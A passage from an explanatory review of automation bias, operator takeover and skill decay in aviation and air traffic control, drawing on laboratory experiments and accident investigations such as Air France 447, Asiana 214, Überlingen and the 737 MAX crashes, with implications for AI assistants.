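| Certified controllers, air traffic control | 75% | False alarms | 0.49 |
| Students, simulated flight | 60% | Misses | −1.01 and 0.37 |
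| Students, simulated flight | 60% | False alarms | −2.23 and −2.37 |
| Visual search on a screen | 67% | Not known | 2.89 and 3.23 |

In the flight simulation, an aid with many false alarms did much more harm than one with many misses, which fits the prediction about crying wolf. The aid with false alarms helped the certified controllers more than the one with misses, but it was also somewhat more reliable. Across all the studies, Rein and colleagues found no dependable relationship between an aid's false-alarm rate and its effect. An apparent relationship reversed when they removed four extreme results.

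There is probably no single reliability threshold, because an aid's value depends on how well people do without it. In Skitka's experiment, the aided students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event the aid got right and lost about 0.5 for each one it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way whatever the aid's reliability, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five, which puts the threshold near 80%. If the unaided students had done better on ordinary events, the aid would have had less to add and the threshold would have been higher.

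"Percent correct" can also be misleading when dangerous events are rare. The hypothetical conflict detector described earlier classifies 95% of all cases correctly, although only about 2% of its alerts are for real conflicts. The same problem arose with the FAA's Conflict Probe, a tool that looks up to 20 minutes ahead for conflicts. Engineers had tested it on recorded traffic, shifting the flights in time so that some of them would conflict. The tool's reliability was above the whole range of plausible thresholds when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for every harmless pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below the range when they did not.

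More recent evidence also weakens the idea that performance drops suddenly when an aid's reliability falls below a certain level. In two experiments with 36 students each, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked students to sort shapes into circles and ellipses, some easy to tell apart and some difficult. In some trials, an aid suggested an answer and was right either 82% or 50% of the time. In others, there was no aid.

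In the first experiment, each session used only one kind of aid, and the students received feedback after every trial. The 50% aid slowed them down compared with working alone but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. With only two possible answers, that aid was no better than guessing, and the feedback meant students could learn to discount it. In the second experiment, the conditions alternated at random. The 82% aid made students more accurate on difficult shapes, while the 50% aid again slowed them without significantly changing their accuracy.

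Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from the first experiment for getting fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong. They took these scores as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. Extreme automation bias could produce the same scores, so the exclusion probably made the better aid look safer than it was.

### Attempts to make people check

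Researchers have looked for ways to reduce these errors, including adding a second person. In Skitka's second experiment, students working in pairs did no better than students working alone. The experiment used 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

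People often make less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an experiment in which three-person groups watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. But the results from student crews are weak evidence against having two pilots, because the student co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems at the same time and had none of the drilled calls and responses that airline crews use. A parallel study of professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it included no pilots flying alone, so it could not measure what a second pilot contributed.

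The same student experiment tested three other remedies:

- **Ordering people to check.** Some students heard that they must verify every instruction against the map and gauges, not merely that they could. They did not make significantly fewer errors.
- **Prompting them each time.** The word "Verify" appeared with every instruction for half of the students, and it made no difference.
- **Teaching them about the bias.** Students who learned about both kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. With ordinary training the figure was 3.84. They missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

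Teaching was the only one of these that worked, but the students who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It did nothing for omission errors, probably because a silent failure, unlike a wrong instruction, doesn't prompt people to check, so they have to keep searching for it.

Letting people experience an aid's failures may do more to make them check its advice than describing those failures. In 2008 the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those who met some of the aid's rare failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have. This remedy would be fairly inexpensive for pilots and controllers because they already train in simulators. However, a single laboratory experiment cannot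 establish how long the extra vigilance lasts.

Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reduced both kinds of error in students by holding them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. When Mosier and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whatever the researchers had told them. Professionals may already feel as responsible as an experimenter can make them. It is also possible that careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable, in which case more pressure from an airline would achieve little.

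### Explaining the aid and showing its uncertainty

Another approach is to make the aid's workings more transparent, so that people can better judge when to follow it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two versions of this approach in a simplified task where students steered a ship to avoid one other vessel. The rules of the sea generally required them to turn right and pass behind it. An aid recommended which way to turn, and sometimes it recommended left, apparently against the rules.

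The first experiment had 72 students and 32 situations that called for a turn. The aid was wrong in four of them. Before starting, the students learned that it weighed the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the rules. They followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48% in an earlier experiment, where the aid did not take the rules into account. The students also followed fewer of the wrong recommendations, 68% compared with 85%. An explanation should have both of these effects.

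The evidence for it is thin, however. The researchers changed the aid's method as well as the explanation, and they compared different groups of students tested at different times. Their introduction gives the earlier figure for left turns as 63%, which would mean no improvement unless that figure covers a different set of trials. They also report inconsistent safety results, writing in one place that the ships passed at safer distances than before and in another that the distances were equivalent. Explaining an aid beforehand is easy and could plausibly help, but this experiment does not establish how much.

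The second experiment was a fairer test because it compared students who saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation with students who did not, 56 in all. This time the aid was right in 24 of the 32 situations. The confidence figures had no significant effect on how often students followed the aid, how much they trusted it or how safely they steered. Students who saw the figures followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for those who did not. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it gives no evidence that the figures improved students' judgement.

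The confidence figures themselves may partly explain this result. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right but displayed a confidence of only 75 to 80%. On the hardest, it was right 59% of the time and displayed 65 to 69%. Its accuracy differed by 41 percentage points between the two, but its displayed confidence differed by only about 10. A student who took the figures at face value would have seen little reason to treat the recommendations differently. The experiment shows that adding a confidence figure is not enough, but a display that distinguished good advice from bad more clearly might still work.

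Even without useful figures, students relied on the aid less when it was less accurate. They followed 81% of its recommendations on the easiest problems and 64% on the hardest, where it made most of its errors. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on the aid more when a problem was hard. They also cite a 2023 analysis of many experiments, which found that transparency generally made people and automation more accurate together, including when the automation failed. The kind of information shown seems to matter more than whether any is shown.

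### Failures in the laboratory and failures in service

Experimenters decide who gets the aid and when it fails, so they can attribute a difference in performance to the aid more confidently than accident investigators or survey researchers can. The comparison between Skitka's two groups is good evidence that having an aid caused people to miss events they would otherwise have caught. Metzger and Parasuraman found the same kind of loss in experienced controllers.

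The size of the loss is much harder to generalise to real operations. In Skitka's first experiment the aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, or about once every five and a half minutes. No airline or control centre would keep such a system. If people check less as failures become rarer, operators in service might catch an even smaller share of failures than the students did. But operators also have years of practice, other tools to check against and colleagues who may notice what they miss, and their mistakes have much more serious consequences than a lower score. The experiments cannot show which of these opposing effects is larger.

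When an experiment makes failures realistically rare, each participant meets so few that the catch rate is hard to estimate precisely. Suppose 20 controllers each work a long session with one failure, and 10 of them catch it. The 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate would run from about 27% to 73%. A second failure in the same session would add data, but by then the controllers would know that the aid can fail. Researchers can narrow the interval by recruiting more people, but that is expensive if they need working controllers rather than students.

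Scripted errors also differ from those of an AI system. Experimenters usually choose failures that participants can catch by checking, as in Skitka's study, where the gauges were always accurate. An AI assistant may fail mostly on unusual or ambiguous traffic that also misleads a diligent controller, and few of these experiments would have detected that.

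## Experiments on taking back control and keeping skills

Bainbridge thought an operator needs both a current picture of the situation and practised skill when taking over. The picture can fade within minutes of handing a task to a machine, while the skill fades over months or years, so researchers study them with different experiments.

### Taking over after a spell of watching

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, an early form of AI, and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the change from making decisions to watching the system make them. If so,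 giving operators more information to watch would solve only part of the problem.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. There were too many to clear, so the person or the computer had to choose which to clear first. In some of the ten-minute trials, the researchers switched the task to full manual control three times, for a minute each.

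In normal running, the students handled the most boxes when they made all the choices and the computer helped to carry them out, and fewer when the computer also helped to devise the strategy. But Endsley and Kaber (1999) found in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload* that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the task for them. In a 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley said that recovery was slowest when people had been able to queue tasks for the computer in advance. Controllers who line up clearances for software to send later might have the same difficulty.

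### How large is the trade?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more within one stage of a task or extended to a later stage, such as choosing an action. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by people's results, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

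| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine performance and worsen performance after a failure. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Ignoring ties, a tau of +0.51 means that about three in four comparisons went in the predicted direction, and −0.34 means that about two in three did. The results for awareness and workload were of borderline statistical significance. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how many seconds people would lose or how many conflicts they would miss after a failure.

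The tradeoff looked much steeper in six experiments comparing automation that only informs people with automation that also recommends or takes an action. In these experiments, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This further supports caution about automating decisions, but only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and Manzey was an author of both. The box-clearing experiments also suggest that people benefit from carrying out actions themselves, as well as from choosing them.

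Most of the 18 experiments involved students. One exception was Metzger and Parasuraman's study of qualified controllers. The meta-analysis scored it as showing no effect, even though the controllers had detected one conflict better without the inaccurate aid.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not apply to them.

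Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the automation in this experiment never failed. It guided crews through procedures, and a valve in the plant failed instead. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. In its awareness test, crews had to say which plant readings were important, but a crew taking over would need to know the current values of those readings.

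The point about the valve is a strong one for cases where the assistant itself fails. But operators also need assistants that work properly when something else fails, such as an engine, and the nuclear result is encouraging for those cases.

Wickens and colleagues also give weight to the crews' own ratings, which showed more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Such ratings are weak evidence, because a meta-analysis of 37 studies, cited by Endsley (2023) in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, found very little relation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures. Both sides want more experiments with professionals doing realistic work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open in such settings.

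### What airline pilots retain

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, too short for anyone to lose a skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) instead tested people who had used automation for most of their careers. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A co-pilot working for the researchers did routine tasks on request but never pointed out a mistake.

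To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots fly some stretches on autopilot, some by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and some by hand using only the basic instruments. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or leaving the course.

These skills had mostly lasted, though only two of the 16 pilots said they even sometimes practised without the flight director. During the arrival, pilots made speed errors on 8% of assignments with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% on basic instruments. These differences could have been due to chance. The clearest problem came after an abandoned landing, when pilots flying by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle made speed errors on 12 of 32 assignments, compared with only 2 on basic instruments.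 Using part of the automation in this busy phase of flight seems to have been harder than using none.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking involved in navigation. Normally a flight management computer tracks the route and steers the aircraft along it. Without the computer, the pilots had to use radio beacons, which none of them practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so nearly all still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made no errors.

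The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the alerts that would have announced them.

| Fault | Pilots who mentioned a problem | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
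| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the problem in time. All five who failed to compare the faulty altimeter with the others strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed fault led to a first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off at least four warnings before they resolved the problem.

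An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes during normal flying whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds had wandered 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they were flying by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating, and so had lost practice at navigating on their own.

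That explanation is plausible, but with 16 pilots the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who concentrate well might also navigate better for reasons unrelated to automation. The researchers had no scores from before the pilots' years of automated flying and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not rule out that navigation is simply harder than hand-flying.

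In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills declined significantly. This makes it more likely that the airline pilots had lost some ability to navigate unaided. However, the 1971 pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots can still rehearse a task mentally by following what the computer does.

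### Surprise

Operators may also fail to use a skill they have when they do not expect to need it. Psychologists distinguish startle, a reflex set off by something sudden and intense, from surprise, which occurs when events do not match expectations.

In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they regularly practised. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies came unexpectedly. Annemarie Landman and colleagues found a similar effect in 2017, when 20 airline pilots recovered from a stall in a simulator. The pilots departed from the trained recovery steps more often when the stall surprised them than when they expected it.

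These experiments are better evidence about surprise than about startle, since pilots in a simulator know they cannot be hurt. They also give reason to doubt trials of AI assistants in which operators know the assistant is about to fail, because such trials probably make taking over look easier than it would be in service.

### Could AI weaken skill without the user noticing?

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance Accelerate Skill Decay and Hinder Skill Development*, argue that AI assistants may damage skills more than conventional automation does, because thinking skills fade faster than physical ones and AI takes over more of the thinking. An autopilot holds a heading, for example, but an AI assistant might also recognise a problem, weigh the options and recommend a new heading.

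They also argue that users may not notice the decline. People who stop doing a job know they are out of practice, but experts who work with an assistant still do the job every day with good results, so they have little reason to ask how they would manage alone. Trainees may be worse off, because they could perform well with the assistant without ever acquiring the skill.

Macnamara and colleagues offered this as a theory and knew of no research that had tested how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Evidence from medicine followed in 2025, when Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

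The fall is large enough to matter, but nobody assigned patients at random to be examined with or without AI, so the later group may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors' workload may also have changed. The result doesn't show whether the doctors noticed any decline. It is plausible that they didn't, since the study on situation awareness found that people judge their own awareness poorly, but knowing what is happening now is different from knowing how good one's skills are.

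Experiments have shown that pilots' thinking skills fade without practice and that many experienced pilots navigate poorly when the computer is off. The claims that AI assistants would speed up this decline and that pilots or controllers would fail to notice it are still inferences. An airline or control centre could test both by asking pilots or controllers to predict their scores before an exercise without the assistant, and repeating the exercise over several years.

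### Keeping people able to take over

The FAA recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand to maintain their skills, but practice has to exercise the skill at risk. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, which spares them much of the work of reading the instruments. Flying by hand also does little for navigation skills if the computer still manages the route. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, and cite evidence that inexpensive computer-based simulators can maintain such skills, though their study did not test whether extra practice works. Britain requires controllers to work a minimum number of hours each month, but hours spent supervising an AI system might not maintain the skill of controlling traffic without it.

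Training with unannounced failures in the simulator has more direct support. In 2018 Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots on the same set of control problems. One group met the problems predictably, and the other met them unpredictably and in varied forms. The second group then coped better with a new, unexpected problem. The experiment was small, and the test came soon after training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

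Varying the practice probably matters as much as making it surprising. In the 747 study, pilots whose airlines had them practise puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than other pilots, perhaps because the practice covered only a few familiar failures. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, designed a harder kind of scenario that crews cannot pass by recognising a rehearsed emergency. In it, faults in an Airbus A330's automated fuel system obscure a more serious failure.

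Another approach is to keep operators involved in decisions throughout. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), pilots in a simulated combat task responded faster to a separate monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to fire than when the computer did everything. Endsley and Kiris's results also support this approach. Researchers have run more experiments on it than on either of the other two remedies, but most participants were students, and few of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether it preserves skills.

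Leaving more decisions to people also gives up some of the benefits of automation. Onnasch and colleagues found no moderate degree of automation that improved routine performance without worsening performance after a failure. If a control centre buys an assistant to handle more traffic but has controllers make more of the decisions, it would lose part of the extra capacity. Controllers who practise without the assistant only when traffic is light will get little preparation for losing it when traffic is heavy. They would have to practise for that in a simulator.

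## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators study working professionals in real danger and can often reconstruct events to the second from flight recorders and radar data, though they cannot control conditions as experimenters do. They aim to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, as the BEA, the French investigation bureau, explains in its *Final Report* (2012) on Air France 447. The best-known cases involve autopilots, automatic throttles and alerting systems rather than AI assistants, but an assistant could fail its users in many of the same ways.

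### An autopilot that disconnected

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice blocked its speed sensors. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The aircraft was otherwise flying normally, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. Until then, the pilots needed only to keep the nose and the engine power roughly where they were.

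On Air France Flight 447, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the crew may have thought the warning was false, or mistaken the aircraft's shaking for a sign that they were flying too fast.

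The automation also gave the pilots misleading cues before the crash, which killed all 228 people aboard. The flight director disappeared and reappeared, sometimes with commands to raise the nose. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that the pilot may have been following these commands, though the BEA could not explain every nose-up input. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that the stall warning depended on, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. If the pilot then lowered the nose and the speed rose, the warning could start again, which made the correct action seem like a mistake.

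Bainbridge had warned about sudden takeovers like this one. Being out of the loop only partly explains the accident, because the crew also lacked the training and clear displays they needed after taking over.

### An autothrottle in the wrong mode

On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, were too high on their approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that started a climb toward the higher altitude the crew had already set in case they had to abandon the landing. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle.

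This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD. In this mode it leaves the throttles wherever the pilot puts them. Roger Cox, an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) who worked on the case, explains that Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could adjust the power briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle. The pilot flying thought that the autothrottle was still controlling the speed.

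The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. According to the NTSB, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same moment, but they never were. The aircraft passed through the correct approach path about 500 feet above the ground, descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle. At 90 feet, its speed was 110 knots, when it should have been 137. The pilot monitoring called out "speed" and added power, but the aircraft hit a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

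The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent first among the causes. The other causes were that the crew unintentionally turned off speed control, monitored airspeed poorly and decided too late to abandon the landing. The NTSB listed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors.

### Two safeguards with opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates between aircraft so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The German investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed how the collision happened in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

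| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert appears at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, whose controllers then try eleven times to phone Zurich |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev crew to climb and the 757 crew to descend; both start descending |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds once in the Zurich control room, and nobody hears it |
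| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The 757 crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend.

The controller was working alone because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was handling traffic at two workstations while technicians worked on the equipment. They had switched off the direct phone lines, and he did not know that their work had also disabled the visual conflict alert. The BFU calculated that this alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving him ample time to separate the aircraft.

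The controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend came too late to maintain the required separation, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not directed the 757 to descend as well. The Tupolev crew could also have avoided the collision by following TCAS instead.

The rules did not clearly establish whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their orders conflicted. One international document warned pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS order, while another described TCAS as an aid and left the decision to the pilot. Controllers also could not see TCAS orders, because nobody had activated the data link that could have sent them to the ground. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS over the controller, but operational records show that they do not always do so. Developers who give pilots and controllers separate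 AI assistants will have to decide in advance which assistant takes priority when the two conflict.

### Automation at fault

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were trying to counteract an automated system called MCAS. Boeing had added it to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The system used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

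On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people.

After that accident, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond. When MCAS activated on Ethiopian Airlines 302 on 10 March 2019, the crew followed the instructions and cut power to the motor that MCAS used. But the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the pilots to turn the manual trim wheel. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

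The NTSB's 2019 review of Boeing's safety assumptions found that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by producing the nose-down movement that MCAS would cause. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault behind that movement, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings that the accident crews also had to deal with. Researchers testing AI assistants could make the same mistake if they script a wrong recommendation but leave every other display correct.

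"Over-reliance" describes these accidents poorly. The Lion Air pilots could not have decided how far to trust MCAS, because they did not know it existed.

### A crew that coped

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, broke apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of messages, many with a procedure to carry out. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the messages before preparing to land.

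Some of the system's messages advised the pilots to move fuel between tanks, but they doubted that the fuel system was intact and decided against it. When their landing software failed to produce an answer, they checked the figures they had entered and tried again. The software then calculated that they could stop with 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

This crew had more time to think than the crew of Air France 447, which hit the sea within minutes, because their aircraft was still controllable. They also had five pilots in the cockpit, including two who were there to assess others, so one could fly while the rest checked messages and questioned decisions. The case is therefore weak evidence that flying with fewer pilots is safe. It also shows a limit of automated advice, since the crew's decision about the fuel depended on damage that the monitoring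 system had not taken into account.

### A conflict alert in a busy tower

The NTSB's final report on the Washington collision of January 2025, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes in unusual detail how a controller's workload built up. These are the numbers of aircraft on the controller's frequencies:

| Time before collision | All aircraft | Helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
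| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

The controller had been making about 4.5 radio transmissions a minute, but this rose to 7.7 in the last three minutes. Talking and listening on the radio took up 60% of the last two minutes, and some pilots were calling at the same time.

Under the tower's procedures, a separate controller should normally have handled helicopters until 9:30 that evening, though supervisors could combine the helicopter position with another. The positions had been separate for only about 80 minutes that day, and since June 2024 supervisors no longer had to record why they combined them. The supervisor on duty had enough staff to split the positions but saw no need to, recalling that the tower was working only "one helicopter at a time". The supervisor rated traffic complexity at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the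 assistant controller rated it at 4 and the controller rated it at 3 or 4.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA give supervisors a tool for assessing such risks. Even simple software that counted aircraft and radio calls would have shown that the supervisor's impression was wrong, though it would have helped only if the supervisor had acted on the counts.

The conflict alert activated 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. During that instruction, one of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of it. The instructor pilot replied that they had the aircraft in sight.

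The controller's question did not tell the crew where to look, and the NTSB found that a direction such as "ten o'clock" would have helped. Controllers said they often got alerts for aircraft that were already flying apart. The alert's tone was audible in 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision, although some of these transmissions picked up the same alert. The NTSB asked the FAA to make alerts reflect the severity of a conflict and then train controllers on the improved system.

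Investigators also simulated the collision with newer avoidance equipment aboard the jet. The jet's TCAS warned of traffic but could not issue instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground. In simulations where the newer equipment could issue them at lower heights, the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. This is good evidence that the equipment would have helped in this encounter, but it doesn't show how many unnecessary manoeuvres the equipment would call for near runways on ordinary days. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first establish whether the change would be safe.

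### Over-reliance or bad design?

To conclude that people relied too much on a machine, investigators need evidence that those people left a task to it despite having a reason and an opportunity to check its work. They compare what the displays showed with what the crew did and said, and look at what the manuals and training taught. They also try to find out whether other qualified people would have done the same.

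The BFU found no sign of over-reliance or complacency in the 757 crew at Überlingen. The voice recording showed that the pilots had been checking the weather at alternative airports and keeping track of the flight. When TCAS issued a command to descend, they switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and flew the manoeuvre by hand. The aircraft still collided, although the crew had relied on the automation appropriately.

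In its investigation of Air France 447, the BEA studied 13 earlier events in which crews of similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable speed readings. It found no indication that any of those crews had carried out the full procedure for this failure, yet all of them had continued safely. Failing to call for the procedure was therefore common, which suggests a weakness in training or in the procedure itself. Unlike the other crews, the Air France 447 crew pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

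The two explanations are harder to separate when a design invites the error. After the Asiana accident, the NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported. Hart also said that designers trying to compensate for human unreliability had created opportunities for new and more serious errors, according to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014). Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it. KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about this behaviour before the accident, which is stronger evidence of a design problem than the airline's complaint afterwards.

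Investigators also disagree with one another. The Ethiopian authorities attributed the second 737 MAX accident to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but wanted the findings to include the crew's handling of the trim and engine power. Both countries had a stake in the findings, because Boeing is American and the Ethiopian government owns the airline. The order in which a report lists causes partly reflects a judgement about who could most reasonably have prevented the accident, which investigators cannot determine from the flight data.

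### The objection to "complacency"

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that words such as "complacency" often relabel an accident instead of explaining it. An investigator sees that a pilot missed something, infers that the pilot was complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason for the miss. This reasoning is circular unless separate evidence shows how the pilot was dividing attention.

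Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure complacency and situation awareness, and that these measures predict performance. This defends the experiments well but helps much less after an accident, because flight recorders don't show where the pilots were looking or what they would have done without the machine.

Before the Überlingen collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, saw them start to do so, and then turned to the other workstation, where another crew was calling. He had no way of knowing that TCAS had told the other aircraft in the collision to descend too. The label "complacent" could easily mislead here, because someone might apply it knowing only that a collision followed.

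Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge what came before it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending thought it had been more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who knows that an alert was real may overestimate how clearly it stood out among the false ones.

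Investigators can reduce this problem by looking for evidence that does not depend on the outcome. The NTSB attributed the Washington instructor pilot's failure to find the jet partly to expectation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. This is also an inference about the pilot's mind, but several facts support it. Only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals in the previous year had used the runway the jet was approaching, so the pilot had good reason to expect traffic elsewhere. Just before the collision, the pilot suggested moving left, which made sense only if the traffic was on the right.

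### What accident reports leave out

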